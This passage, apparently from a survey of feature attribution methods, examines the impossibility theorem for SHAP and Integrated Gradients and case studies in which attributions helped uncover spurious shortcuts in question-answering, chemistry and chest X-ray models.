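| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), changing x₁ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2, while changing x₂ to 0 does nothing. Yet if all four rows are equally likely, SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.5. Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output from the average of 0.5 to 1, and revealing x₁ after x₂ lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, so the two contributions of x₁ cancel. The credit for x₂ comes from the rows where x₁ is 0, but x₁ is 1 in the prediction being explained. An engineer who used these scores to decide how to change the prediction would try x₂, the wrong feature. Létoffé and colleagues prove that such failures also occur in smooth models whose output can't change abruptly.

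### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in a rich enough class of models, these functions exist for every input and every feature.

They treat the reading of a score as a hypothesis test. An engineer wants to know how the output behaves as one feature moves by up to δ in either direction. She has two candidate answers, for instance that the output stays the same (the null hypothesis) and that it rises (the alternative). She sees the scores for this input and may use any rule to decide, including one that flips coins. Two numbers measure how good her rule is:

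- Specificity is the probability that she correctly keeps the null hypothesis, in the worst case over all models for which it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability that she correctly rejects it, in the worst case over all models for which the alternative is true.

Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem is that for any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as IG and SHAP do,

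specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule for reading the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range the engineer is asking about. For IG, this means the feature's baseline value is more than δ from its current value. For SHAP, which averages over training examples, a single example outside the range is enough. Second, the class of models must contain functions that follow either candidate answer near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

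The proof changes the model far from the input until it gets the desired score. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the engineer asks about the range from 0.9 to 1.1. In this range, model A outputs x, which rises, and model B outputs 2 − x, which falls. Both output 1 at the input, so by completeness the score is 1 minus the output at the baseline. We can choose any outputs outside the range. For either model, a straight line from the edge of the range to an output of 1 at the baseline gives a score of 0, and a line to −4 gives a score of 5. We can give either model any other score by changing its output at the baseline in the same way.

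Now give A and B the same score. If the engineer's rule rejects the null hypothesis with probability p when she sees this score, it does so for both models. Her specificity is then at most 1 − p and her sensitivity at most p. Knowing the prediction wouldn't help her, because both models output 1. (With several features, linearity allows the same construction in a model where the others have no effect.)

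If the baseline differs from the input in only one feature, its Integrated Gradients score is exactly the effect on the model's output of changing that feature to its baseline value. This is the same as its occlusion score, so Integrated Gradients adds no information in this case.

### Why the gradient escapes for tiny changes

The plain gradient depends only on the model's behaviour right at the input, so changing the model's behaviour far from the input doesn't affect it. When the input changes by a small enough amount, the output changes by roughly the gradient times that amount. Bilodeau and colleagues use this to show that, for small enough changes, a test based on the gradient can perfectly distinguish sensitive models from insensitive ones, while IG and SHAP still do no better than guessing.

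The gradient's advantage is real but narrow, because how small the change must be depends on the model. Their proof sets the size of the change after fixing the model. For any size chosen in advance, a rich class also contains functions that are flat at the input but rise steeply just beside it, and their gradient at the input is zero, as it is for a constant function.

### Wrong signs in a very simple class

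The theorem doesn't cover simple classes of models, but the sign of a score can be misleading for them too. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score and the slope at x = 1 differ in sign at least a quarter of the time for suitable baselines.

For example, if n = 2, the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, then the score at x = 1 is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. When a is between 0.5 and 2.5, the score is negative even though raising x would raise the output. This happens for about 30 percent of the models.

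But what a score implies depends heavily on what the reader already knows about the model. Someone who knew that the model had the form ax² − x could recover a from the score and then predict the model's output for any input. She would go wrong only if she took the score's sign to show whether increasing x raises or lowers the output.

### Networks trained on real data

Training might produce only well-behaved networks, whose attribution scores can be interpreted in the usual way. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and abalone age) and three datasets of small images (handwritten digits, clothes, and everyday objects and animals). They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network.

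To find out what each network really did, they made 20 copies of an example in which one feature moved across a range of 10 percent of its spread in either direction, and ran the network on all of them. They then asked whether the scores could have predicted the answers to two questions:

- Recourse: does increasing the feature lead to a higher output than decreasing it? The test used the score with its sign.
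- Spurious features: does the output vary unusually strongly with this feature, by more than in 80 percent of comparison cases? The test used the score's absolute value.

Each test was repeated with 40 cutoffs to rule out a bad cutoff as the cause of poor results. SHAP and IG performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. For IG, a baseline of zeros (the average, for the rescaled tables) generally did worse than a baseline of each feature's minimum, though both were often near chance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

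Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simple enough for the slope at the input to help predict the effect of a 10 percent change. The questions also suit local methods, since both are about what happens near the input. These experiments didn't test IG for its intended use, which is to show which features account for the difference between the model's output at the input and at a baseline.

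The image results are harder to apply to debugging, because each feature was a single pixel and the tests sampled only ten pixels per picture. Engineers usually want to know about a region, such as a hospital's tag or a patch of snow, rather than one pixel, and the experiments don't show how well the summed scores of a region would do. IG's poor result on digits was partly due to its black baseline, against which black pixels score zero. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient has no baseline and did no better on images.

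### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that we can't rule out misleading scores by looking at the scores alone, but the scores of a particular trained network may still be accurate. Bilodeau and colleagues defend this standard by pointing out that classical statistics uses it too. A t-test's error rate must stay within its stated limit for every data-generating process that fits the null hypothesis, not just for typical ones. That is a fair defense if someone offers an attribution as proof, say to a regulator. It matters less to an engineer who uses scores to decide what to check next, because she can tolerate some errors. The experiments are more relevant to her than the theorem, and they are discouraging mainly for questions about small changes.

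*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies directly to the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. It calls the theorem unsurprising because it concerns complex functions with many linear pieces, and no linear summary can capture a highly nonlinear model. It presents its own impossibility result as bleaker, since that result applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also objects that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward, whereas it proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features together.

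The complaint about complexity seems wrong, because the proof needs only two linear pieces outside the range of interest, as in models A and B. Besides the negative result, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model directly and work out how many runs this takes. They also extend their theorem to several features at once, so scoring groups is a sensible response to correlated features but doesn't avoid the theorem on its own.

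*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but addresses a different problem. It proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. This happens because many models fit the data about equally well, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues study what one can infer about a single fixed model.

### Assumptions that make scores informative

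*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if, for someone who already knows the prediction and the class that the model comes from, it narrows the possible models to a set that is less able to fit random labels. The gradient of a linear model is informative because, together with the prediction, it determines the whole function. The gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with bounded output. It rules out many candidates, but the rest can still fit random labels just as well as the full class. The same is true of SHAP for decision trees of unlimited depth.

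SHAP values and gradients both become informative once one knows that the model is simple. A known limit on the tree's depth is enough for SHAP, but gradients require limits on both the slope and how fast it changes. If only the slope is limited, the function can still have small wiggles all over it, and the gradient then reflects a wiggle instead of the overall trend.

Günther and colleagues don't settle the case of IG, which they say might behave differently because its path covers more of the input space. A limit on how fast the gradient changes does make it possible to infer the sign of the slope at the input from a large enough IG score. Suppose the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, and the baseline is a distance D from the input. The gradients on the line between them then differ from the gradient at the input by at most βD/2 on average. IG's score for a feature, divided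 by the feature's change, is the average slope on that line. If this average is larger than βD/2 in absolute value, the slope at the input must have the same sign.

With a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and a score of 1, any β below 2 guarantees that raising the feature slightly raises the output. That condition on β excludes functions like g, whose slope jumps from 4 to −2. The guarantee is nearly useless for images. If 10,000 pixels each differ from the baseline by 0.5, D is 50, and a pixel's average slope must exceed 25β for the guarantee to apply. No β exists for a ReLU network, because its slope jumps at its kinks.

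Günther and colleagues also suggest adding information to the explanation itself. A developer could show that the explanation changes only slowly throughout a region around the input. With that information, a gradient is informative for any model with a limited slope. The stability test gives a rough check of how slowly the explanation changes. An informative explanation narrows the possibilities, but it may not answer the engineer's question.

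#### When zeros do mean that a feature is irrelevant

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a dataset and drop the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can remove a feature the function depends on, even when the average is exactly zero. In their example, all the data lie on a ring in the plane. The function varies with the first feature around the ring, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it. SHAP combines feature values from different examples, which produces inputs off the ring, and the function's values there cancel out its variation on the ring.

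Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the table independently before computing SHAP values, so that the average also includes unrealistic combinations of feature values. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination, the model doesn't use that feature. They also prove that if the model's output lies between 0 and 1, there are d features and the average is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε on the shuffled data. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error.

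The bound is strict in practice. With ten features, guaranteeing a mean squared error below 0.01 requires an average SHAP value of at most 0.0001. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say there are better ways to select features, and offer the shuffling as a fix for people who use SHAP for this anyway. Still, the result shows that a single zero is almost no evidence of whether the model uses a feature, while zeros for every combination of values show that it does not.

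#### Shapley values as statistical tests

*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects Shapley values to p-values. For a binary classifier, they test whether the distribution of the model's output changes when, for example, a patient's age is revealed in addition to blood pressure and weight. They prove that each contribution to a Shapley value gives upper and lower bounds on the expected p-value of such a test, and that the Shapley value gives an upper bound for an overall test. A large enough value can therefore support a statistical claim.

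The test requires knowing how the hidden features are distributed given the visible ones, which is rarely possible for real data. It also uses the version of the Shapley value that accounts for correlations, which gave credit to body mass index in a model that never received it as an input. The test can therefore show that a feature carries relevant information, but it can't prove that the model reads that feature.

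### Running the model instead

The most direct way to find out what happens when a feature changes is to change it and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes if one wants a guarantee. They assume that the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. The engineer draws n random values of the feature within a distance δ above its current value, and declares the model sensitive if the output rises in any of the n runs. If the model really ignores the feature, she never raises a false alarm. If the output rises by at least ε somewhere in the range, her sensitivity is, by their formula,

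1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If the output rises by ε and its slope is at most L, it stays above its original level for a distance of ε/L on both sides of the peak. This stretch is 2ε/L wide, so each random run lands in it with probability 2ε/(Lδ).

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run succeeds with probability 0.4. Five runs all miss with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so the sensitivity is 92 percent. For ten features that change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a run has to land in the right stretch for all ten. The probability drops to 0.4¹⁰, about 1 in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost at roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity of over 90 percent. (By the formula, 20,000 runs give 88 percent, and 90 percent takes about 22,000.)

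The formula overestimates sensitivity when the peak lies at the edge of the range, because half of the stretch is then outside the range. Each run succeeds with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4, so five runs give a sensitivity of 67 percent and eleven runs give 91 percent. With ten features and a peak at the edge of every feature's range, each run succeeds with probability 0.2¹⁰, and 90 percent sensitivity requires over 22 million random runs.

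Choosing the values deliberately takes far fewer runs. For one feature, with increases of 0.009, 0.025 and 0.041, every point in the range is less than 0.01 from a tested value, so these three runs are certain to detect a rise of 0.01. For ten features, trying all combinations of these increases takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs and is also certain to detect the rise. The number of runs still triples with every added feature, so neither approach works for all the pixels of a photograph. Engineers also seldom know L, and a larger L requires more runs.

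These numbers are what it takes to rule out any effect of any small change. Most debugging questions are narrower. A refused borrower might ask whether a credit score 50 points higher would have changed the decision, or an engineer might ask how one X-ray's diagnosis would change if she replaced the hospital's tag with plain background. Answering either question takes one more run of the model.

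## Going from an attribution to a confirmed fault

An engineer has to think of the hospital's tag before she can test what happens without it. Attributions can suggest which change to test, but they can't replace the test, because of the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

### The procedure

The usual way to look for faults is error analysis, which means collecting a model's wrong predictions and looking for what they have in common. It often misses spurious signals, because a model that uses one gets the right answer wherever the signal is present. (The arthritis network's errors may include many arthritic knees without a tag, but the engineer would have to notice something that isn't in the picture.) A search with attributions should therefore cover correct predictions too. For the arthritis network, it could go like this:

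| Step | In the arthritis example | What it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. State the suspected fault | The network uses something other than the joint. | Inventing a story to fit whatever the maps show |
| 2. Attribute many predictions | Compute maps for 1,000 X-rays, most of them correctly diagnosed. | Building a theory on one odd image |
| 3. Aggregate the scores | Add up the scores in each region and count how often each region comes first. | Remembering only the striking maps |
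| 4. Form a hypothesis that could fail | Covering the tag lowers the probability of arthritis. | Vague claims, such as that the network "looks at the corner" |
| 5. Change the input | Cover the tag in a fresh set of X-rays and run the network. | Scores that don't match the network's behavior |
| 6. Run a control change | Cover a patch of the same size elsewhere. | Blaming the tag for an effect that any edit would have |
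| 7. Repair | Remove the tags from the training data and retrain. | Patching single predictions and leaving the cause |
| 8. Test again | Repeat steps 5 and 6, and try X-rays from a hospital that uses no tags. | A repair that fails, or that moves the network to another shortcut |

How to aggregate attributions across inputs depends on whether a feature means the same thing in every input. For a word or a table column, an engineer can average the scores directly. Positive and negative scores can cancel in an average, so it helps to also count how often the feature ranks at the top. A given pixel shows something different in every photograph, so she has to group pixels into regions first, or sort whole heat maps by similarity.

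### A worked case: questions about photographs

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues carried out most of these steps on a network that answers questions about photographs by choosing among 3,000 common answers. Its accuracy was 61.1 percent. They suspected that its answers depended little on the question and that test accuracy did not reveal this.

"Did the Model Understand the Question?" uses IG to explain the probability that a visual question-answering model gives its chosen answer. The baseline is the same photograph with an empty question, so the scores divide only the question's effect among its words. The paper leaves out cases where the empty question produces the same answer, because there is then no change of answer to explain. This exclusion is sensible, but it also removes the cases where the suspected fault, ignoring the question,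 is at its worst.

One question asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were. The network correctly answered "very", but only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. It still answered "very" when asked "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

To see whether this was typical, Mudrakarta and colleagues counted how often each word was among the top scorers. The leading words were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". They then deleted all but the top words from the questions, at first keeping only "color". With no question at all, the network kept 44.3 percent of its original accuracy, or about 27 correct answers in 100. With only "color", it kept more than half, so most of that accuracy came from the photograph.

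The hypothesis was that generic words trigger a type of answer regardless of what the rest of the question means. If so, adding such words to a question without changing its meaning should make the model answer wrongly where it had been correct. The control prefixes consisted of words with low attribution scores.

| Prefix | Built from | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 61.1 |
| "in not a lot of words" | High-scoring words | 35.5 |
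| "in not many words" | High-scoring words | 32.5 |
| "what is the answer to" | High-scoring words | 31.7 |
| All three combined | High-scoring words | 19.0 |
| "tell me" | Low-scoring words | 51.3 |
| "answer this" | Low-scoring words | 55.7 |
| "answer this for me" | Low-scoring words | 49.8 |
| All three combined | Low-scoring words | 46.9 |

In the combined rows, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly with each of the three prefixes. Without the control, one would attribute the whole fall from 61.1 to 19 percent to the trigger words. The control prefixes alone lower accuracy by 14 points, so part of the fall comes from adding any words at all. Because the controls are also shorter on average, the fairest comparison is probably between the two four-word prefixes, "in not many words" and "answer this for me", where the difference is still large, at 17 points.

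Mudrakarta and colleagues also tested words with low attribution scores. They replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "childhood" or "tweet". The network gave the same answer as before to 75.6 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

A separate experiment, on a network that answers questions about a paragraph, tested whether scores predict which edits will work. The edits were misleading sentences that other researchers had added to the paragraphs. Across 1,000 examples, the added sentence failed to change the answer 63 percent of the time if it lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 40 percent of the time otherwise. The scores therefore helped predict the network's behavior, but not nearly well enough to make the edits unnecessary.

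Error analysis would have missed the fault in the bricks example, because "very" was the right answer. Earlier researchers had found, without using attributions, that such networks often settle on an answer after reading only part of the question. IG identified the particular words the network relied on, which let Mudrakarta and colleagues write prefixes that made it answer incorrectly. They didn't retrain the network.

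Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, repeated the prefix test on a later model, Pythia, using questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. The strongest combination of phrases lowered accuracy from 53 to 38.16 percent, close to the 35.43 percent that Pythia reached with no question. But "answer this for me", a control phrase in 2018, also lowered accuracy, to 46.27 percent, compared with 42.29 percent for "in not many words". Halbe had computed the attribution scores on a different model, in which "this" was a high-scoring word. A control phrase for one model may not work as a control for another, so it's safer to choose one using scores from the model being tested.

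### Right answers from the order of a table

Mudrakarta and colleagues also studied Neural Programmer, which answers questions about a table by choosing a short sequence of operations. Asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it used an operation that picks the first row. The answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. IG attributed much of this choice of operation to the word "gold" and to matches between the question and the column names. With an empty question, the network would have chosen the maximum instead, which was the correct operation for the original question.

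To measure how much such habits mattered, they ran the network on altered tables that other researchers had prepared, and accuracy fell from 33.5 to 23 percent. Accuracy fell much further, to 3.3 percent, when they added phrases built from trigger words, compared with 27.1 percent for control phrases.

Error analysis would have skipped the medal question because the answer was right. But Neural Programmer's operations are visible, so anyone who read them could have seen the "first" operation without computing gradients. IG linked that operation to the words that triggered it. Mudrakarta and colleagues suggested training on altered tables and noted that a different model had gained 7 percent in accuracy that way, but they didn't try it on Neural Programmer.

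### The first two finds

In the chemistry network from the 2017 IG paper, atoms with different neighbors had identical scores, although a network that accounts for an atom's surroundings should treat them differently. Sundararajan and colleagues checked the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine atom features with atom-pair features, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each kind contributed identically.

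This case is unusually clean because engineers could confirm the fault by reading the network's design, without testing edited inputs. Error analysis would have been unlikely to find the flaw, because it affected every molecule and the wrong predictions wouldn't have stood out as a group. An engineer would have seen only a network that was somewhat less accurate than it could have been.

The other finding came from a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a date or yes/no. For a question that began "did charles oakley play more minutes", the name "charles" had a high score for the yes/no type. Sundararajan and colleagues call this an undesirable correlation but report no test of it, so the fault is unconfirmed. It would take a few runs to replace "charles" with another name and, as a control, one neutral word with another. The question also begins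 with "did", which is enough to identify the type, so the prediction might well stay the same after the name is replaced.

### Perfect accuracy on the wrong chemistry

McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, made aggregation more exact by using labels based on known rules. They took real molecules from a public database and labeled each one as "binding" to an imaginary protein if it satisfied a rule, such as containing a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring (three common molecular fragments). They did this for 16 rules, balanced each resulting dataset and trained two kinds of network on it.

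They measured the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random binding molecule above a random non-binding one. They also defined an attribution AUC for atoms. For a rule that requires a fragment, it is the probability that a random atom in the fragment has a higher IG score than a random atom outside it. For a rule that forbids a fragment, they reversed the signs of the scores. A value of 1 means that every atom in the fragment ranks above every atom outside it, and 0.5 is chance.

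One of the networks had an AUC of at least 0.992 on all 16 rules, but its attribution AUC ranged from 1.0 down to 0.67. For the rule with the amine, ether and phenyl ring, its AUC was 0.995 and its attribution AUC was 0.7. Either IG was wrong or the network had learned something other than the rule. McCloskey and colleagues tested which it was by editing molecules. In one molecule that satisfied the rule, several ring atoms had high attribution scores they shouldn't have had. Altering those atoms and inserting a carbon between them and the amine lowered the predicted probability of binding from 0.97 to 0.20, though the molecule still satisfied the rule. They found at least one such edit for every rule whose attribution AUC wasn't high.

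"Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry" tests a network on a rule that chemists might plausibly propose for a real protein, ADRB2. The rule requires a benzene ring joined by two carbons to a charged amine. The network's AUC was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11 because the scores consistently highlighted only the charged amine. The network still gave a molecule edited to break the rule a 0.995 probability of satisfying it.

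Error analysis could not reveal the fault here, because the network made essentially no errors on the test data. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* recounts that earlier studies had exposed biased binding models by other methods, namely clustering the data and cross-validating. It argues, however, that only observing which parts of the input a model uses can prove that it has learned the physics. Attribution scores alone cannot prove this, but the edited molecules do show that the networks had learned the wrong rule.

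The ADRB2 result shows that a network can't learn this rule from these molecules, but it doesn't show that any drug-discovery model in use was faulty, because all the labels came from the rule, not from laboratory measurements. The edits also had no control, and McCloskey and colleagues don't report how often an equally small change to low-scoring atoms would have flipped a prediction.

*Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction* (Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee, 2021) applied the approach to real reactions. It studied the Molecular Transformer, which takes the starting chemicals as text and predicts the product. The target output was the difference in probability between two plausible products.

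In one type of reaction, a new group attaches to a benzene ring, and the group already on the ring determines where. For a ring carrying fluorine, the model correctly predicted that the new group would attach opposite the fluorine (the "para" position), but the fluorine had a low attribution score. Kovács and colleagues therefore replaced the fluorine with groups that direct the new group to a different position, called "meta". The model still predicted para. In the training data, para is the correct answer for 98 percent of reactions of this type.

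An engineer could have found this fault without IG by sorting the errors by reaction type, since the rare meta reactions would have been among them. The same paper describes a larger problem that was found without attributions. Many test reactions were very similar to reactions in the training data, and when Kovács and colleagues removed the overlap by comparing molecules, accuracy dropped from 90.4 to 74.6 percent. For another reaction type, where the prediction was absurd, they looked up the most similar training examples instead of computing IG and found that the database held only seven reactions of that type.

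### Sorting thousands of heat maps

Words and molecular fragments are easy to count across inputs. Features in photographs are harder to count, so Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues clustered heat maps instead in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) They computed the heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, not IG, for two image classifiers on a benchmark of 9,963 photographs.

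Two image classifiers, an older type based on Fisher vectors and a neural network, had almost the same average precision on horses, 80 and 82 percent. For some photographs, however, the Fisher vector classifier's attribution scores were highest in the lower left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they added it to a photograph of a sports car, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The neural network served as a control. It hardly reacted to the missing tag, which shows that the erasure hadn't spoiled the picture of the horse.

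People can't inspect thousands of maps by eye, so the method, which Lapuschkin and colleagues call SpRAy, sorts them:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink each map to a small grid, here 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to its most similar neighbors, and divide the resulting graph into groups.
4. Look at a few maps from each group.

The number of groups can be estimated from the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links. The Laplacian has one eigenvalue of zero for each group with no links to the others. In practice the groups overlap a little, so one counts the eigenvalues near zero that come before a jump.

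For horses, the groups of heat maps corresponded to a horse with its rider, a tag in upright photographs, a tag in wide photographs, and the hurdles of riding competitions. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate them this way, so the heat maps were needed to find these groups.

SpRAy also found a fault that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square images, so the software extended each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For airplanes, this usually produced plain blue bands, and the network had learned to use them. The researchers then confirmed that a different kind of padding strongly affected the network's output.

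If someone has drawn boxes around the objects, there is a simpler way to aggregate. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive score of pixels outside the box by the average inside it:

ratio = (average positive score outside) / (average positive score inside)

A high ratio means that the classifier relies on an object's surroundings. The Fisher vector classifier had a high ratio for boats because it relied on water, and it labeled a shipwreck on dry land an airplane. Surroundings can be legitimate evidence, so a high ratio only shows which classes an engineer should examine first.

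Clustering attribution maps on a coarse grid works well for signals that stay in one place, like a tag in a corner or a band along the edge. The maps for a watermark whose position varied between pictures would probably fall into many different groups. A person also still has to recognize that a group is suspicious.

### Markers on chest X-rays

A problem much like the hospital tag in the arthritis example arose in 2020, when many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The teams typically took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks with 408 positive images, mostly from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images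 from a single American hospital system.

The networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Simpler networks did no better. The loss also persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted as positive only those images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a mismatch in what counted as a positive case didn't explain it.

DeGrave and colleagues then computed Expected Gradients, with COVID-negative training images as baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

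| Change | Effect on the log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of a negative image | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

(The last column is calculated from the reported p-values, which equal the number of larger effects plus one, divided by 1,001.) An increase of 13.85 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about a million. Four arbitrary patches had even larger effects, which shows why the control is necessary. Edits that have nothing to do with the hypothesis can greatly change the output of a network like this, although some of those four patches may have overlapped the marker.

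The drop in performance at new hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps suggested possible causes. They also pointed to faults that testing at a new hospital could miss. Patient position differed between positive and negative images in both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, so a network that used it would keep part of its accuracy on the new X-rays. The swaps covered only a few images, but the team also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. This network often added or removed markers, and its altered images reliably fooled the original networks.

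### Removing the signal from the data

The obvious fix is to collect or edit data so that the signal no longer predicts the label. Kovács and colleagues tested this with artificial reactions. A model trained on equal numbers of para and meta products soon predicted the two equally often on a balanced test set, which shows that the architecture could learn the difference. With 10 percent meta products, longer training reduced the bias but didn't remove it. With about 1 percent, close to the real data, the model never learned to predict meta products. Kovács and colleagues didn't rebalance the real database, which would have required many more meta reactions than it contains.

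For the X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues trained new networks on positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. These networks also did well on images from their own collection and poorly on others. The positives and negatives were still not fully matched, since the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets dated from different periods. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing and improving the data had a sizable effect, while changing the architecture had little. He and DeGrave recommend that each hospital contribute both positive and negative cases, which is probably the better remedy.

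If markers and borders are the problem, a quicker option is to remove everything except the lungs from the images before training. Bassi and Attux did this in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. The high attribution scores then fell on areas that radiologists also considered important, but the results still showed a bias from the source of the images.

A shortcut can lie inside the lungs as well. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a classifier can separate a dataset's COVID-19 cases from the rest, the property predicts the label, and a network could use it as a shortcut. COVIDx, a widely available collection, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. A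 network that relied on contrast could produce a heat map centered on the lungs, which would look correct because attributions show which pixels the network uses but not which property of those pixels.

### Penalizing attributions during training

If the engineer can't remove a signal from the data, she can try to discourage the network from using it. For the hospital's tag, she would train the network to minimize

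prediction error + λ × Σ (score of each tag pixel)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Erion and colleagues designed Expected Gradients partly for this kind of training. In one of their experiments, they penalized differences between the scores of neighboring pixels, and the resulting image classifiers coped better with noise. This shows that a penalty on attributions can change what a network learns. But smoothness is a general preference, and the experiment wasn't an attempt to remove a known shortcut.

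A penalty on IG scores can also reach zero while the fault remains. Let j be 1 if an X-ray shows joint damage and t be 1 if it has a tag, and suppose the network computes

F = t × (2j − 1)

For a damaged joint with a tag, the output is 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the output's slope with respect to the tag variable t is 2α − 1 at the point (α, α), which averages to zero as α goes from 0 to 1. The tag's score and the penalty are therefore both zero, yet covering the tag lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the training data also included tagged X-rays of healthy knees, the tag would score −1 on those images and the penalty would take effect. A dataset where the tag nearly always accompanies the disease may contain too few such images.

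Using the same X-ray with the tag covered as the baseline closes this loophole. Only the tag's pixels change, so by completeness their scores add up to the effect of covering the tag. If they are all zero, covering the tag has no effect on the network's output for that X-ray. But the engineer might as well penalize the difference between the two outputs directly, which takes two runs of the network and no integral.

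Either way, she has to know where the signal is and test again for other faults, because a network that can no longer use the markers may rely more on the arrows or the position of the shoulders. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recommends looking for such problems before training and warns that simply adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

### Searches that find nothing

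A team that finds a tag in the corner of its horse photographs can publish the finding, but a team that spends a month on heat maps and finds nothing usually has no reason to write it up. Nobody knows how many searches fail this way, so these cases can't be used to estimate how likely an engineer's own search is to succeed.

A few papers do give some evidence of failure. Lapuschkin and colleagues at first overlooked the padding, and Tan and colleagues reported math failures in language models that they couldn't explain.

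It's also hard to tell a successful check from a missed fault. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* applied IG and three other methods to models that predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins. The methods often picked overlapping sets of atoms, and these tended to touch the protein. That is encouraging, but a model that relied on a shortcut could produce the same attributions if the atoms that touch the protein also identified a family of similar drugs. To measure how often attributions miss a fault, researchers need models with known faults, and in practice they have to plant those faults.

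## Experiments with faults planted on purpose

To plant a spurious signal, researchers add it to the training images of one class and train a network as usual. They then check that the network relies on the signal, since it could have learned the task without it. If it does, they know what a correct attribution should highlight and can compare that with what IG or another method highlights. They can also show the maps to people who don't know about the fault and ask whether the model is fit for use. The experiment also needs a sound model, because if the maps of both models highlight the signal, an engineer can't tell from a map which model she has.

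### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods on faults planted in the training data, the model's parameters and the test inputs. For the training-data fault, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

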